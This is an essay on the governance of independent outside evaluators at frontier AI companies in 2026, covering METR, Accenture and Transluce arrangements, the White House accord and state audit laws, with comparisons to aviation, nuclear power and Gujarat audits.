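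In the late 1990s, airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions and the government formed a safety team to study accident data and agree on changes. The team aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years, and later reported a cut of 83 percent. That figure does not come from a controlled comparison, and flying was already becoming safer. The airlines' international trade association also requires its members to pass regular safety audits by accredited independent organisations.

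Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew four lessons from each industry, using regulators' documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They argue that voluntary programmes can make an important contribution in AI by using companies' own expertise. They address five of their recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators, so they do not treat self-regulation as a replacement for government.

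Aviation and nuclear power had advantages that AI companies lack. A regulator could already ground an airline or shut a reactor, which gave companies a reason to listen to their peers before it stepped in. In the 1980s most American power companies had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing one another how they ran their plants. AI companies regard their training methods as their main competitive advantage. Reactor owners also knew that an accident at one plant could close all the others. AI companies may be starting to share that fear after the Hugging Face attack, but so far each has mostly brought in its own outside evaluators rather than its rivals' engineers.

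### The September pledges

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring outside evaluators into the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have carried out these pledges in different ways.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six members have company computers and office space, and can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions of things like customer data and parts of a model's design. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need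 Anthropic's permission to publish.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no fee from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models. In August METR said that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably risk offending a company. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it could still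 lose a valuable partner by writing a critical report.

Anthropic seems to agree that funding its own evaluator is a poor arrangement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company said pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment also included pooled funding.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, for which Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve each team member, can refuse requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. Transluce can disclose what access it requested but did not get, and it says its access is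 not comparable to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, saying that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms Transluce published support much of the article's criticism. Some screening of reviewers is reasonable, since a stranger with access to unreleased models is a security risk, but it also lets a company quietly turn away sceptical reviewers. Nobody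 has shown that OpenAI did this.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and office space | METR can publish it, with limited redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The rules for reporting are still unsettled |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, and the public a redacted one |

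None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. Like those examiners, the evaluators have daily access, but a bank does not choose its examiners, and their regulator can order the bank to change. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

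METR's earlier work at Anthropic, which began before the pledge, shows that an evaluator without that power can still tell the public things a company's own report does not. Anthropic had published a report in August on the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated how much development had sped up.

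The public could not check METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details could help other companies go faster and so increase the danger METR was worried about. That is a real reason, but withholding the details also suits Anthropic commercially. Anthropic announced its delay in pre-training 25 days after METR published, but it is unclear whether METR's findings contributed to the decision.

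### The accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording.

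The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments because it asks for a particular kind of outside check and names who should act on the result. In the terms of human-subject research, it is a written principle that calls for procedures and independent review but leaves each company to supply them. The company picks the auditor, and the signatories did not settle who pays. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The board committee decides whether a bad finding stops anything, and directors have a duty to the company's shareholders.

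Companies that ignore the accord lose only some goodwill, whereas hospitals in 1966 could lose their grants. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal group called the Super Intelligence Force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the group's announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

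Illinois has gone further by requiring annual audits by law from 2028. A company cannot drop a legal duty the way Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law also binds its rivals, which removes part of the disadvantage of acting alone. California has introduced a register of auditors. This could help with a question Desai (2026) raises about the accord in *Schellman CEO*, which is who audits the auditors. Her own firm sells AI audits, so it might benefit from stricter standards for auditors.

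In Gujarat, compulsory audits by certified auditors were unreliable while each plant chose and paid its own auditor. If AI companies choose and pay their auditors under the state laws, those auditors will face the same temptation to please their clients, and a register of auditors will help only if someone rechecks part of their work and removes those who get it wrong. Annual audits are also slow compared with AI development. OpenAI shelved one version of Astra and released the next within about seven weeks, so an auditor could report a serious fault in a model that the company had already replaced. Whether such a finding stops anything will depend on whether state officials can act on it between audits and have staff who understand it.
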